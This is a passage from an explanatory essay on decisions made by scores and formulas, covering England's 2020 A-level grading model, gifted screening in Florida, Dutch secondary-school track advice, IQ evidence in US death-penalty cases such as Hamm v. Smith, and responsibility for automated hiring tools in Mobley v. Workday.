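| School's past results | 0% | 10% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Typical results for past students | 4% | 16% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Typical results for this class | 6% | 22% | 48% | 76% | 92% |
| Forecast for the class | 1.8% | 15.4% | 42.2% | 75.4% | 91.8% |
| Students out of 20, by the forecast | 0 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
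| Students out of 20, by teachers' grades | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 19 |

Finally, the boards matched the teachers' ranking to the forecast. The top three students get an A, the next five a B, the next seven a C, the next three a D and the last two an E. Eight of the 20 get one grade lower than their teachers proposed.

Amina is top of the class, and her teachers gave her an A*. But 1.8% of 20 students is about a third of a student, so she gets an A. Her essays affect her grade only through the ranking, and her GCSE results count only as one of the 18 records behind the forecast. She still has a slim chance of an A* because the boards' last step was to convert each student's position into a mark, with 100 marks per grade, and then set national grade boundaries to bring each subject's results close to a national forecast. Amina's position gives her about 595 marks, and an A* provisionally starts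 at 600.

### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

In a class of four, one student makes up a quarter of the results, so a school's past percentages are a poor guide. Ofqual measured a class's size by the harmonic mean of the number of current and past students, 2 / (1/current + 1/past), which is low if either number is low. Below 5, students received the teachers' grades. Above 15, the model used the teachers' ranking of students but not their grades. Between 5 and 15, the teachers' grades had a weight that fell as size rose. For example, a class of six with 12 past students has a size of 8, so the teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 8) / (15 − 5) = 70%.

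Ofqual expected this to favour small classes, because teachers tend to grade generously. It could have kept national results steady by lowering grades further in larger classes, but it chose not to penalise those students for other schools' generosity. The advantage depended on the subject. About 70% of schools and colleges entering students for German had groups small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, compared with 9% for mathematics.

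Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 exams. Among schools with at least ten entries, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Coming within one grade is a loose standard, since giving every student in England a B would have met it for 68% of entries that year. The test also assumed that each school's ranking of its students was correct, and nobody could check the rankings that teachers sent in for 2020. In Ofqual's defence, ordinary exams are imprecise too. The model predicted the exact grade about as often as an ordinary examiner's marking leads to the grade that a senior examiner would have given.

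### The reversal

When the results came out in August, the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades, nearly always by one grade. The year group as a whole still did slightly better than in 2019, with the share of grades at A or above up 2.4 percentage points, but some students lost a university place by one grade.

Emails published in Schools Week (Dickens, 2021) show that critics had warned beforehand that students would be judged on their school's record and "not on individual merit", and that improving schools would suffer. Ofqual had decided not to count a school's upward or downward trend because, it told schools, few of them improve or decline steadily enough over three years for a model to predict their next results (Ofqual, 2020). That is a good statistical reason, but the decision meant that students at a school that really had improved were judged by its older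 results.

There is less evidence that the model mainly marked down poor students, as many people suspected. In Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), the gap between teachers' grades and calculated grades is larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. But even if the model treated rich and poor students alike on average, a brilliant student at a school with weak past results, like Amina, could still lose her A*.

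The process "did not command public confidence" (Ofqual, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*), and the government gave way within days. Each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, so at least 37.7% of grades must have been an A or above, half as many again as in 2019, and at least 13.9% an A*. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers these final grades.

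Nobody can know which method was more accurate for individual students, because they never sat the exams. The teachers' grades were almost certainly too high overall. But the research in which formulas beat experts gives the model only limited support. Those formulas combined several facts about each person, whereas Ofqual's used only one fact about how Amina compared with her classmates, which her teachers supplied.

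### Screening every child in a Florida district

Until 2005, a large school district in Florida relied on parents and teachers to suggest first- and second-graders for its gifted programme. According to NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?*, the district then screened these children using IQ scores and ratings of traits such as motivation and creativity. Children whom nobody suggested did not take the IQ test.

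The district then began to screen all children, and the economists Card and Giuliano (2015) studied the effects in *Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students*. The share of poor and minority children in the gifted programme rose sharply, although the admission standards stayed the same. Those standards already included a lower IQ cut-off, 116 instead of 130, for children who were poor or still learning English. Card and Giuliano compared the newly identified children with those who would have got in anyway, and found that parents and teachers had too rarely suggested Black and Hispanic children, poor children, children still learning English, and girls for the programme.

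*Universal Screening for Gifted Education*, an article in TEMPO, a Texas magazine on gifted education, puts the rise among under-represented groups at 180%. An invented example shows how testing everyone can have so large an effect. Suppose that 20 poor children and 60 better-off children in a year group would reach their cut-offs. If adults suggest only 7 of the poor children and 48 of the better-off children for testing, the programme admits only those children. If everyone takes the test, it admits all 80. The number of poor children admitted rises by 186% and the number of better-off children by 25%, although the children's abilities and the cut-offs are the same.

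In this example, better-off children still outnumber poor ones by three to one. Screening corrects for adults who overlook able children, but not for whatever causes the scores to differ. A critic of IQ tests could also ask whether the cut-off picks the children who would gain most from the programme. TEMPO reports that children found by screening made similar academic gains to children whom adults had suggested.

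The result does not show that teachers judge badly when they study a child closely, because many of them may never have considered whether a quiet girl who was still learning English belonged in the programme. Screening required the district to consider every child. A school could also do this by asking its teachers to assess each pupil, but the study did not compare screening with that alternative.

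### Placement in Dutch secondary schools

At about 12, Dutch children move to secondary schools with separate tracks. The vocational tracks, called vmbo, have several levels. The two higher tracks are havo, which leads to universities of applied sciences, and vwo, which leads to research universities. Primary-school teachers recommend a track, and a child can start on a higher one only in exceptional circumstances.

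Until 2014, children took a test before the teacher gave this advice. The result pointed to a track, and the advice matched it for 75–80% of children. The government then had teachers give their advice first. If a child later did better on the test than the advice implied, the teacher had to reconsider the advice but could leave it unchanged. Since the 2023–24 school year, teachers have had to raise the advice in such cases, unless they can give reasons why this would not be in the child's interest. A low result never lowers the advice, so it is in effect a minimum.

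The new rule led teachers to raise their advice much more often. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the Dutch education ministry to parliament, reports that about 28% of children do better on the test than their first advice implied. Teachers used to raise the advice for fewer than 30% of these children. In 2024–25 they raised it for 71%, or about one in five of all children. Teachers underestimate some groups more often, including girls, poor children, children outside the cities and those whose first advice is vmbo. They also more often underestimate children whose families come from outside Europe, but the ministry attributes this mainly to poverty, because the difference disappears when children from equally well-off families are compared.

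### Did the raised advice turn out to be right?

The best evidence comes from the years when raising the advice was optional. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (Ichino, Mealli and Viviens, 2025) studied children who started secondary school in 2015 and 2016. Like the study of Virginia's judges, it compared people on either side of a cut-off, here children who just reached the score for a higher track and children who missed it by one point on a scale from 501 to 550. Teachers could normally raise the advice only for children who reached the score, and did so for 4% to 20% of them, depending on the track.

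Ichino and colleagues then asked what each child would have done with and without a raised recommendation. Some children will finish a harder track if a teacher recommends it and will otherwise stay in the easier one. The test led teachers to move up at least 6% of these children. Teachers also moved up at least 7% of the children who will finish in the easier track whatever the advice, and who therefore only have to change track later if they start higher. Because these are shares of two different groups, whether the policy did more good than harm also depends on how many children are in each group, and on how much worse it is to miss a track one could have finished than to try a track and leave it. The researchers conclude that a ban on raising the advice would be justified only by giving unrealistically high weight to the harm of changing tracks. They also found that the test made the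 advice fairer to poor children and immigrants.

Another study of the optional rule, *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* (2023), found that the first advice had been too low for most of the children near the cut-offs who moved up because of their score. But their teachers had looked at the result and agreed with it. The compulsory rule also moves up children whose teachers would have refused, some of them for good reasons. Early figures are encouraging, since the share of children who drop to a lower track after the first year has risen only slightly. The first children to start secondary school under the compulsory rule have only recently reached their third year, and the government is still studying their progress.

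A rule that only raises the advice also lets chance errors in test scores push it up but never down. A child who has a good day may move up a track permanently, while one who has an equally bad day keeps the advice she already had.

In *Themarapportage doorstroomtoets 2024* (2024), the PO-Raad, the association of primary-school boards, wanted less emphasis on the compulsory raising of schools' recommendations and tests that were easier to compare. Schools can choose among six tests, and in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief overgang po-vo* (2026), a letter of July 2026, the government acknowledges that results differ between them. Schools that switched from a digital test to a paper one seem to have got better results, while schools with many vmbo children more often choose digital tests that adapt to the child's level. If the format itself causes the difference, a child's track could depend partly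 on which test her school chose. The government plans to have a single provider of both paper and digital tests, from the 2029–30 school year at the earliest.

Parliament has also asked the government to reduce the weight of the test. The government refuses for now, arguing that thousands of children a year would then get advice below the skills they had shown. About 21,000 girls a year now have their advice raised, up from 8,500 before the new test. The government will reconsider if children start to receive broader advice that postpones the choice of track.

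### Why the outcomes differed

The English formula must have been harder to accept because Amina's grade depended on students who had left the school before her, whereas the Florida and Dutch tests measured a child's own answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the children in *Larry P.* had answered the IQ questions themselves and their families still went to court.

In both the California placements and the English grades, pupils could also lose something because of a number. A low IQ score led to a class with little academic teaching, and the English model lowered a teacher's A* to an A. In the Netherlands, a score can raise the teacher's advice but not lower it. In Florida, screening gave a chance to children whom nobody had suggested, without raising the standard for the others. The English reversal also fits this explanation, because the government stopped letting the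 model lower teachers' grades but let students keep a calculated grade that was higher.

The chance to object probably mattered too. An English student had no exam script to have re-marked, and could not appeal against her teachers' ranking. She could sit an extra exam in the autumn, but most university courses would have begun by then. Dutch parents who disagree can go to the teacher or head, and then use the school's complaints procedure. Under the old Florida system, a family had little to object to, because a child whom nobody suggested never received a decision.

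These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributed. England also announced its results nationwide on one day during a pandemic. Public acceptance does not show that a method is accurate, since many students who welcomed their teachers' grades probably got higher grades than they would have earned in an exam.

A score that can only help a pupil is easiest to defend when the school can make room for her. If a Dutch school has more children ready for havo, it may be able to open another class. But a medical school with 200 places can't admit everyone whose grades go up, so when one applicant's grade rises, another may lose her place.

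## IQ scores and the death penalty in the United States

In American death-penalty cases, an IQ score can help determine whether a state may execute a prisoner. A psychologist gives each test in person and a judge hears experts explain the result, with no automated system involved. Even so, courts have argued since 2002 over how much weight to give the score. The Supreme Court took up the question again in *Hamm v. Smith*, a case about a prisoner with five scores just above the usual cut-off, but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering it.

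### What *Atkins*, *Hall* and *Moore* let a score settle

Daryl Atkins abducted, robbed and shot a US airman in Virginia. One psychologist told the jury that Atkins had an IQ of 59 and a mild intellectual disability, which courts then called "mental retardation". Another thought his intelligence was at least average. The jurors could treat a disability as a reason for mercy, which was all the Constitution then required, but they sentenced Atkins to death.

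In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that executing anyone with an intellectual disability violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court ruled this way partly because 16 more states had banned such executions since 1989. The Court also thought that people with intellectual disabilities were less to blame for their crimes and less likely to be deterred by the threat of death.

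The Court took its three-part description of the disability from clinicians: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication and self-care (adaptive functioning), and onset before age 18. But in *Atkins* it left each state to write its own definition, so it did not specify how far an IQ score could determine whether someone had the disability. Alabama, like several other states, required an IQ of 70 or below.

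Florida applied the same cut-off of 70 strictly. Its courts would not hear any other evidence of disability from a prisoner who had no score of 70 or below, and the prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. The Supreme Court ruled against Florida because its rule ignored the standard error, the usual margin by which a score misses a person's long-run average. A state may still use a cut-off of 70, but if a score's error range reaches down to 70, the prisoner must have the chance to present other evidence. A state can still reject a claim because the score is high enough, and Hall accepted that a state could draw a firm line at 75.

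In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Supreme Court limited how judges may use an IQ test's error range. Six of Moore's scores averaged 70.66, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the highest criminal court in Texas accepted only two scores, 74 and 78. The score of 74 had an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas judges thought his true score lay in the upper part of that range, because he had probably been depressed and made little effort on the test, and had good reason to do badly. The Supreme Court held that facts about the individual cannot narrow a test's error range, and that the Texas court had to consider Moore's adaptive functioning. It also criticised that court for relying on lay stereotypes of disability. In 2019, after the Texas court had again ruled against him, the Supreme Court itself concluded that Moore had an intellectual disability.

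After *Moore*, a court could not reject a prisoner's claim of intellectual disability based on one score if that score's margin of error extended to 70 or below. Hall and Moore both had several scores above 70, but the Court did not say how judges should weigh such scores together. Although any one score might be too high by chance, several scores are unlikely to all be too high.

### Smith's five scores

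Joseph Clifton Smith murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. As a student, he had scored 75 and 74 on IQ tests, and his school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded", the label at issue in *Larry P.* He scored 72 on a test for his sentencing in 1998. Years later, when a federal court agreed to examine his disability claim, he scored 78 on a test by his own expert and 74 on one by Alabama's expert.

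Both experts considered more than the scores. Alabama's expert thought that Smith's uneven results across subtests pointed to a learning disability. He estimated that Smith's true ability was higher than the 74 he had measured, partly because of how Smith had interacted with him in person. Smith's expert argued that Smith's poor schoolwork and weak planning skills showed that the scores were consistent with an intellectual disability.

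The federal trial court called it a "close case". It heard that Smith had never kept a bank account and struggled to buy groceries, but also that he could read at an eleventh-grade level, which his own expert admitted did not fit the diagnosis. In 2021 the court found that Smith had proved his disability and acknowledged that the result depended largely on which expert it believed.

An appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that Smith's lowest score, 72, could mean an IQ of 69. The Supreme Court asked whether the appeals court had relied on that figure alone. The appeals court replied that it had instead taken a "holistic approach". The Supreme Court then agreed to consider how courts may assess the combined effect of several scores, and heard arguments on 10 December 2025. It later dismissed the case, saying in a single sentence that it should not have taken it. The dismissal left the appeals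 court's judgment in place, so Alabama cannot execute Smith.

### How five scores can give different answers

The simplest methods use one number from the list. Smith's highest score is 78, his median is 74, and his lowest score minus one standard error of 3 points is 69. The average of all five is 74.6.

Psychologists also use a composite, which treats the five results as one long test and asks how unusual the total is. If all the tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the formula is

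composite = 100 + (sum of distances from 100) / √(5 + 20 × correlation),

where the correlation is the average correlation between pairs of tests. Smith's distances are −25, −26, −28, −22 and −26, which add up to −127. If the tests correlate at 0.8, his composite is 100 − 127 / √21 ≈ 72.3.

A composite can be lower than four of the five scores because most people do better on some tests than on others, so averages over several tests vary less from person to person than single scores do. About 4.5% of people would score below 74.6 on one test, but if the tests correlate at 0.8, only about 3.2% would average less than that over five. The composite expresses that rarer result on the ordinary IQ scale, so it is lower than the average. If the tests correlate less strongly, such a low average is rarer and the composite is lower still.

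The formula is a special case of one that *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) derives for any number of tests from long-established rules of statistics. In the paper's simulations it came within 0.3 IQ points of the correct result, while simple averaging gave results that were too high for people with low scores and too low for people with high scores. The paper also gives a formula for the composite's reliability, which can be used to calculate its error range. The table assumes a standard error of 3 for each of Smith's tests and is only illustrative, since nobody presented these correlations in the case.

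| Method | Smith's result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 | – |
| Simple average | 74.6 | – |
| Median | 74 | – |
| Composite, correlation 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 |
| Composite, correlation 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 |
| Composite, correlation 0.6 | 69.2 | 66.0 to 72.4 |
| Lowest score less one standard error | 69 | – |

CJLF, a legal foundation that supported Alabama, calculated the probability that Smith's true IQ was below 70 in several ways and concluded that it was remote. That follows if all five tests measure the same thing and differ only by chance. The average of 74.6 then has a standard error of 3 / √5 ≈ 1.3 points, and the probability of a true IQ of 70 or below is roughly one in 3,000. But if the tests measure somewhat different abilities and correlate at 0.6, their composite score falls below 70.

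Even people trained in psychology often overlook this. Weber and colleagues asked 75 people who knew the IQ scale, nearly all of them psychology students, to combine scores of 115, 130 and 145 from tests that correlate at 0.5. The correct composite is 137, but 58 answered 130, the plain average, and none mentioned the correlations. Practising experts might do better. In its brief for Smith, the American Psychological Association called both averaging the scores and taking the highest one scientifically unsound. Alabama had suggested both as possible methods.

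### Alito's case for recognised methods

Justice Samuel Alito wanted the Court to tell judges that they may rely on any reasonably sound statistical method, and that a prisoner whose IQ comes out above 70 can lose on that ground alone. He named three methods from a handbook of the American Psychological Association: a composite score with its error range, the median where the ranges of all the scores overlap, and an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined this part of his opinion.

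One of his arguments is that Alabama's law requires Smith to show that his IQ is more likely than not 70 or below, while the appeals court said only that it "could be" that low. The difference matters because the ends of an error range are less likely than the middle. A score of 72 with a range of 69 to 75 is better evidence of an IQ of 72 than of 69.

Alito also criticized relying on the lowest score alone. He imagined a defendant who took a test in each of 12 school years and scored 100 five times, in the nineties five times, in the eighties once and 71 once. Anyone would take the 71 for a fluke, yet under the appeals court's first approach it would prevent the other 11 scores from settling the question. Under that approach, each extra test also makes the threshold easier to reach. For a prisoner whose long-run average is 75, on tests with a standard error of 3, the chance that the bottom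 of the range is 70 or lower is about 25% with one test and 77% with five.

Alito's broader argument is about fairness between prisoners. Without clear rules, he wrote, these cases "will be little more than battles of experts", and whether a defendant lives will depend on which expert a judge finds more credible. *Atkins* had replaced case-by-case judgement with a rule for a whole category of people, partly because Atkins's lawyers argued that juries could not reliably distinguish among them. Alito thought that a loose inquiry into details such as whether a prisoner cooked his own food would make decisions unreliable again, and that such details reveal less about his blame for a murder than the evidence juries used to hear.

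The older research on experts and formulas supports part of this, since it found that judges weigh the same facts differently from case to case. But the studies that followed Meehl could check each forecast against a later event, such as whether a parolee reoffended. No later event will show whether Smith has an intellectual disability, so nobody can measure in the same way whether the formula or the expert is right more often.

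Alito's preferred method might not have led a court to reject Smith's claim, as Alabama wanted. He wrote that courts may reject a claim when the whole range around the composite is above 70. On the assumptions in the table, Smith's range is entirely above 70 if his tests correlate at 0.9 but not at 0.8, and the result changes at about 0.84. The median, which Alito recommends when the figures for a composite are missing, is 74 and counts against Smith. Two methods that Alito considers sound could therefore lead to opposite decisions in Smith's case.

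### Sotomayor's case for clinical judgement

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the Court was right to stop. Nobody in the lower courts had argued for a particular method. None of the three experts, Alabama's included, had calculated a composite, used the median, compared the overlap of the error ranges or relied on the highest score. All three had used their clinical judgement to interpret the scores alongside other evidence. In the Supreme Court, Alabama, Smith and the federal government agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single formula. Smith accepted that a court could consider a composite if an expert offered one.

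She also saw little demand for a rule. Smith's lawyers had found 43 cases in the 12 years since *Hall* in which courts assessed more than one score. Alito preferred a wider count, which came to 56. She knew of no state legislature or appeals court that required judges to combine scores by formula.

She quoted *Hall*'s statement that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". Someone who scores 73 may cope with daily life as badly as someone who scores 67, and clinicians consider daily functioning as well as the score. The American Psychological Association told the Court that the three parts of the diagnosis are intertwined and that clinicians do not assess them one by one. The Arc, a disability organisation that also filed a brief, argued that IQ tests cannot replace clinical judgement and that having several scores can make the analysis harder, especially when one looks like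 an outlier.

Alito answered that clinicians did not develop their criteria for criminal courts. A clinician may diagnose a disability so that a person can get help, and a mistaken diagnosis in that setting has different consequences. Citing *Moore*, he also argued that if Texas could not use Moore's depression to place Moore in the upper part of his score range, an Alabama judge could not use Smith's trouble with groceries to place Smith in the lower part of his. Sotomayor replied that the trial court had not adjusted Smith's scores. It had accepted the full range around each one, found that the ranges left the question open, and looked at the other evidence, as *Hall* requires.

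Alito and Sotomayor disagree about what Smith had to prove. Alabama's definition requires "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)". Alito treats the words in brackets as the test, and in his view shopping habits cannot show what someone would score. Sotomayor treats IQ as evidence of intellectual functioning, so a clinician can use other evidence too. The trial court's wording fits her reading better, because the court found that Smith's "actual functioning" was lower than his scores, not that the tests had measured him wrongly. Alito's reading is closer to the plain words of the definition, though Alabama has no statute or state supreme court decision on how to treat several scores.

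Justices Alito and Sotomayor cited the same page of the same handbook, Alito to support the claim that the median can be a reasonable estimate, and Sotomayor to support the claim that clinicians may interpret the whole set of ranges "using clinical judgment". Joel Schneider, the psychologist whose explanation of composite scores Alito cited, had helped to draft the association's brief for Smith. His explanation is consistent with the brief, which accepts several statistical methods provided that an expert exercises judgement in applying each of them.

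That also weakens the complaint about battles of experts. As Sotomayor pointed out, one of Alito's three methods is an expert's judgement about where the scores cluster. Smith's expert and Alabama's could disagree about that too. A composite would leave them less room to disagree, but they could still argue about which correlation to use.

Thomas wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins* because, in his view, the Eighth Amendment originally restricted only methods of punishment. The common law spared people too disabled to tell good from evil, and the Court has estimated that they generally had IQs around 25. Under Thomas's approach, Smith would lose whether his score was 72 or 62.

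### Whether higher scores deserve more trust

Alito, writing on this point only for himself and Thomas, also argued that when a person has several scores, the higher ones are probably more accurate. Anxiety, tiredness, poor effort or deliberate failure can lower a score, and a prisoner who could be executed if he scores too high has an obvious motive to do badly. Alito quoted a psychiatrist who saw "no reason why" a score would overestimate someone's intelligence.

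It is reasonable to argue that a defendant held back on an IQ test when there are signs of poor effort. But Smith averaged 74.5 on the two tests he took at school, years before the murder, and 74.7 on the three he took afterwards, which gives little support to the idea that he held back once his life depended on the result.

Scores can also err upwards, because a person can guess well or get questions that happen to suit him. Someone whose long-run average is exactly 70 has an even chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five tests. With a standard error of 3, his best score of the five will on average be about 73.5. A rule that relied on the highest score would therefore disadvantage prisoners merely for having taken more tests, just as the appeals court's first approach favoured them for it.

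Sotomayor relied on the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which told the Court that when all of a person's scores lie far below 100, the true score may be lower still. The association called this regression to the mean, which is confusing because regression usually moves low scores up, toward 100. If a test has a reliability of 0.96, people who score 72 will average 100 − 0.96 × 28 ≈ 73.1 next time. The effect the association describes looks more like that of a composite score, where several low results together are rarer than one. The effect is real, but its size depends on the correlations between the scores, and it does not mean that each of Smith's scores was too high.

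### Choices in the formula and limits on judgement

Someone must choose which tests to count and how much weight to give each before any formula can produce Smith's IQ. The Texas court, for example, kept two of Moore's seven scores. Weber and colleagues treat equal weights as a reasonable default but suggest favouring the more precise tests when a person's legal responsibility is at stake. A judge might also favour the tests Smith took at school, since the disability must begin before 18. If the correlations between the tests are unknown, Weber and colleagues prefer an estimate such as the median, which doesn't depend on them.

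The comparison group also affects the result. The intelligence researcher James Flynn stressed that publishers must reset test norms periodically, because the norms determine how people are classified. Suppose the average person would now score 103 on a test with old norms. A prisoner who scores 72 on that test is 31 points below average, which would be a score of 69 on up-to-date norms.

*Hall* requires courts to consider the standard error but does not specify which confidence level to use, so the width of the error range is also a choice. For the 74 that Alabama's expert measured, Sotomayor gave a 95% range of 70 to 79, and Thomas gave a 90% range of 71 to 78. Only Sotomayor's range reaches the cut-off.

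Holistic judgement can also err, sometimes against the prisoner. In *Moore*, Texas judges used what they knew about a man to dismiss the low end of his IQ range, and the Supreme Court forbade it. Alabama's expert raised his estimate of Smith's ability partly because of a conversation. If judges may lower their estimate of a prisoner's ability because he cannot manage a bank account, they may also raise it because he speaks well in court.

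States could reduce both problems by setting the confidence level and the source of the correlations before the next case, and by requiring each expert to explain which facts made the diagnosis differ from what the scores alone suggested. A judge would still have to decide how to weigh Smith's trouble with shopping against his eleventh-grade reading level. But an appeals court could check whether she had held him to the same standard as the previous prisoner, which is hard to do when the record shows only that she believed one expert over another.

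## Who answers when a score decides

A prisoner who loses a disability claim knows which judge ruled against him and can appeal, but a rejected job applicant may not know whether anyone read her file. Several people she has never heard of may each have decided part of the outcome. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which of them should answer for a mistake, and about whether anyone can when the software has learned its own rules.

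### Four people and one rejection

Suppose the test site froze for ten of Dana's thirty minutes, which is why she scored 107. The freight company's hiring manager saw a red flag beside her name, ticked it along with 59 others and clicked "reject".

| | Controlled | Knew | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test developer | The puzzles, the time limit and the norm group | That a score means little if the applicant loses time | That Dana had lost ten minutes |
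| Software vendor | The test site and what appeared on the manager's screen | That the site had frozen, from its server log | How heavily the company relied on the flag |
| Personnel director | The cut-off of 110 and the choice of vendor | That the company could interview only 100 people | That any test had gone wrong |
| Hiring manager | The click | Dana's six years on a night desk, if he opened her file | That the site had frozen, or why the cut-off was 110 |

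The manager could have kept Dana as a candidate, but nobody told him about the freeze. The vendor had a record of the freeze but no say in who got an interview. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", meaning that when many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

The company could have solved the problem in advance by requiring the vendor, in its contract, to report every interruption and the manager, in its own rules, to offer a second test. A vendor or manager who failed to do this would then have been at fault. Without these requirements, the personnel director is the most responsible, because the director bought the system, set the cut-off and could have arranged for the manager to hear about faults.

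### When nobody wrote the rule

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a problem of responsibility that better contracts cannot solve. People are usually responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. A programmer who writes every rule can do both, but when a machine forms its own rules from data or experience, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that they will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed.

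People wrote the answer key and chose the cut-off for Dana's reasoning test, so it is not a machine of this kind, but a model that produces an inferred score might be. Suppose the vendor trains such a model on the records of past dispatchers, and it learns to give lower scores to people from small depots because the few in its data soon left the job. No programmer wrote that rule, the director has never seen it, and the manager sees only that Dana scored 41 out of 100.

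Even so, the developer decided whether to sell the model, and the director decided whether to use it. Either could have tested it by taking 500 real applications, varying only the size of the depot and checking whether the scores changed. Someone who skips an obvious test can't excuse the result by calling it unforeseeable. St George's skipped such a test on a much simpler program.

Not every kind of responsibility depends on foresight. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish blame from other kinds, such as the duty to explain what happened. A company can owe Dana an explanation and a fresh decision even if nobody deserves blame. Under disparate-impact law, an employer can already be liable for a test's effects without having intended them.

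Some of Matthias's gap remains. Even if the developer tested carefully and the company watched the results, the model could give Dana an unfair score that no reasonable check would have caught. Nobody would be to blame, although an institution could correct the mistake. Danaher, the critic of algocracy, thinks people will still want someone to punish, and has called the lack of a suitable target a "retribution gap". In most hiring disputes it is too early to talk of such a gap, because nobody has yet established what the developer tested or what the employer knew.

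### The manager as a crumple zone

When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots took much of the public blame, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

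The freight company's manager could end up in the same position. He cannot see the server log, and if he has an afternoon for 80 files, he gets about three minutes for each. If the company then answers every complaint with "our managers make the decisions", it is using him as a crumple zone. But he would still deserve some of the blame if he had Dana's reference open, had time to read it and knew he could ignore the flag.

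Elish's diagnosis doesn't cover who should do what instead. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron had already made detailed proposals for government agencies in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She described a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules, in effect changing the law without a vote or public consultation. Citron wanted agencies to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every automated decision, so that people could learn the reasons and challenge them. She wanted officials who hear appeals to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also wanted agencies to test their software and to let the public comment before they turned a policy into code.

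Constitutional due process binds governments, so Dana could not demand any of this from a freight company. Applicants who want answers from private firms in the United States have mostly had to rely on discrimination law.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree and a history of anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he already held there as a contractor. He claims that Workday's screening software puts Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. Workday denies this and has argued that he and others who joined the suit were not qualified for every job and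 got some interviews or offers.

Mobley took the unusual step of suing the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed this in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law defines an "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday had actually performed such a task. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

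At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. She called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". A court can close this gap in the assignment of duties by reading the word "agent" broadly. The gap differs from the one Matthias described because the vendor in Lin's example knows exactly what the tool does.

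Lin also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the software only applies the employer's own rule. On that reasoning, Dana would have a case against the freight company over its cut-off of 110 but probably none against the vendor. If the vendor's model decided who counted as a good match, she might have a case against both.

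The lawsuit now concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest for new openings. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024. All three features infer their results and do not test ability, though Mobley says many jobs also required him to take an assessment or personality test.

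Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. To be eligible, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them for hire, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. A claim can therefore succeed even if a recruiter made the final choice. More than 15,000 people joined.

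In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes of applicants, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too costly and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026). According to lawyers at Duane Morris, which defends employers, the plaintiffs' experts found disparities in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. Those figures make chance an unlikely explanation but don't show how large the gap is. If a million people applied from each of two groups, rejection rates of 90% and about 90.8% would be 18 standard deviations apart. With 10,000 people in each group, the second rate would have to be about 96%. The groups' success rates would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule in the first case but fall far short of it in the second.

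The plaintiffs also point to quick rejections at night and at weekends. These suggest that software sent the messages, but the software may have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. By Lin's reasoning, Workday would not be liable for rejections under such a rule.

### Workday's answer

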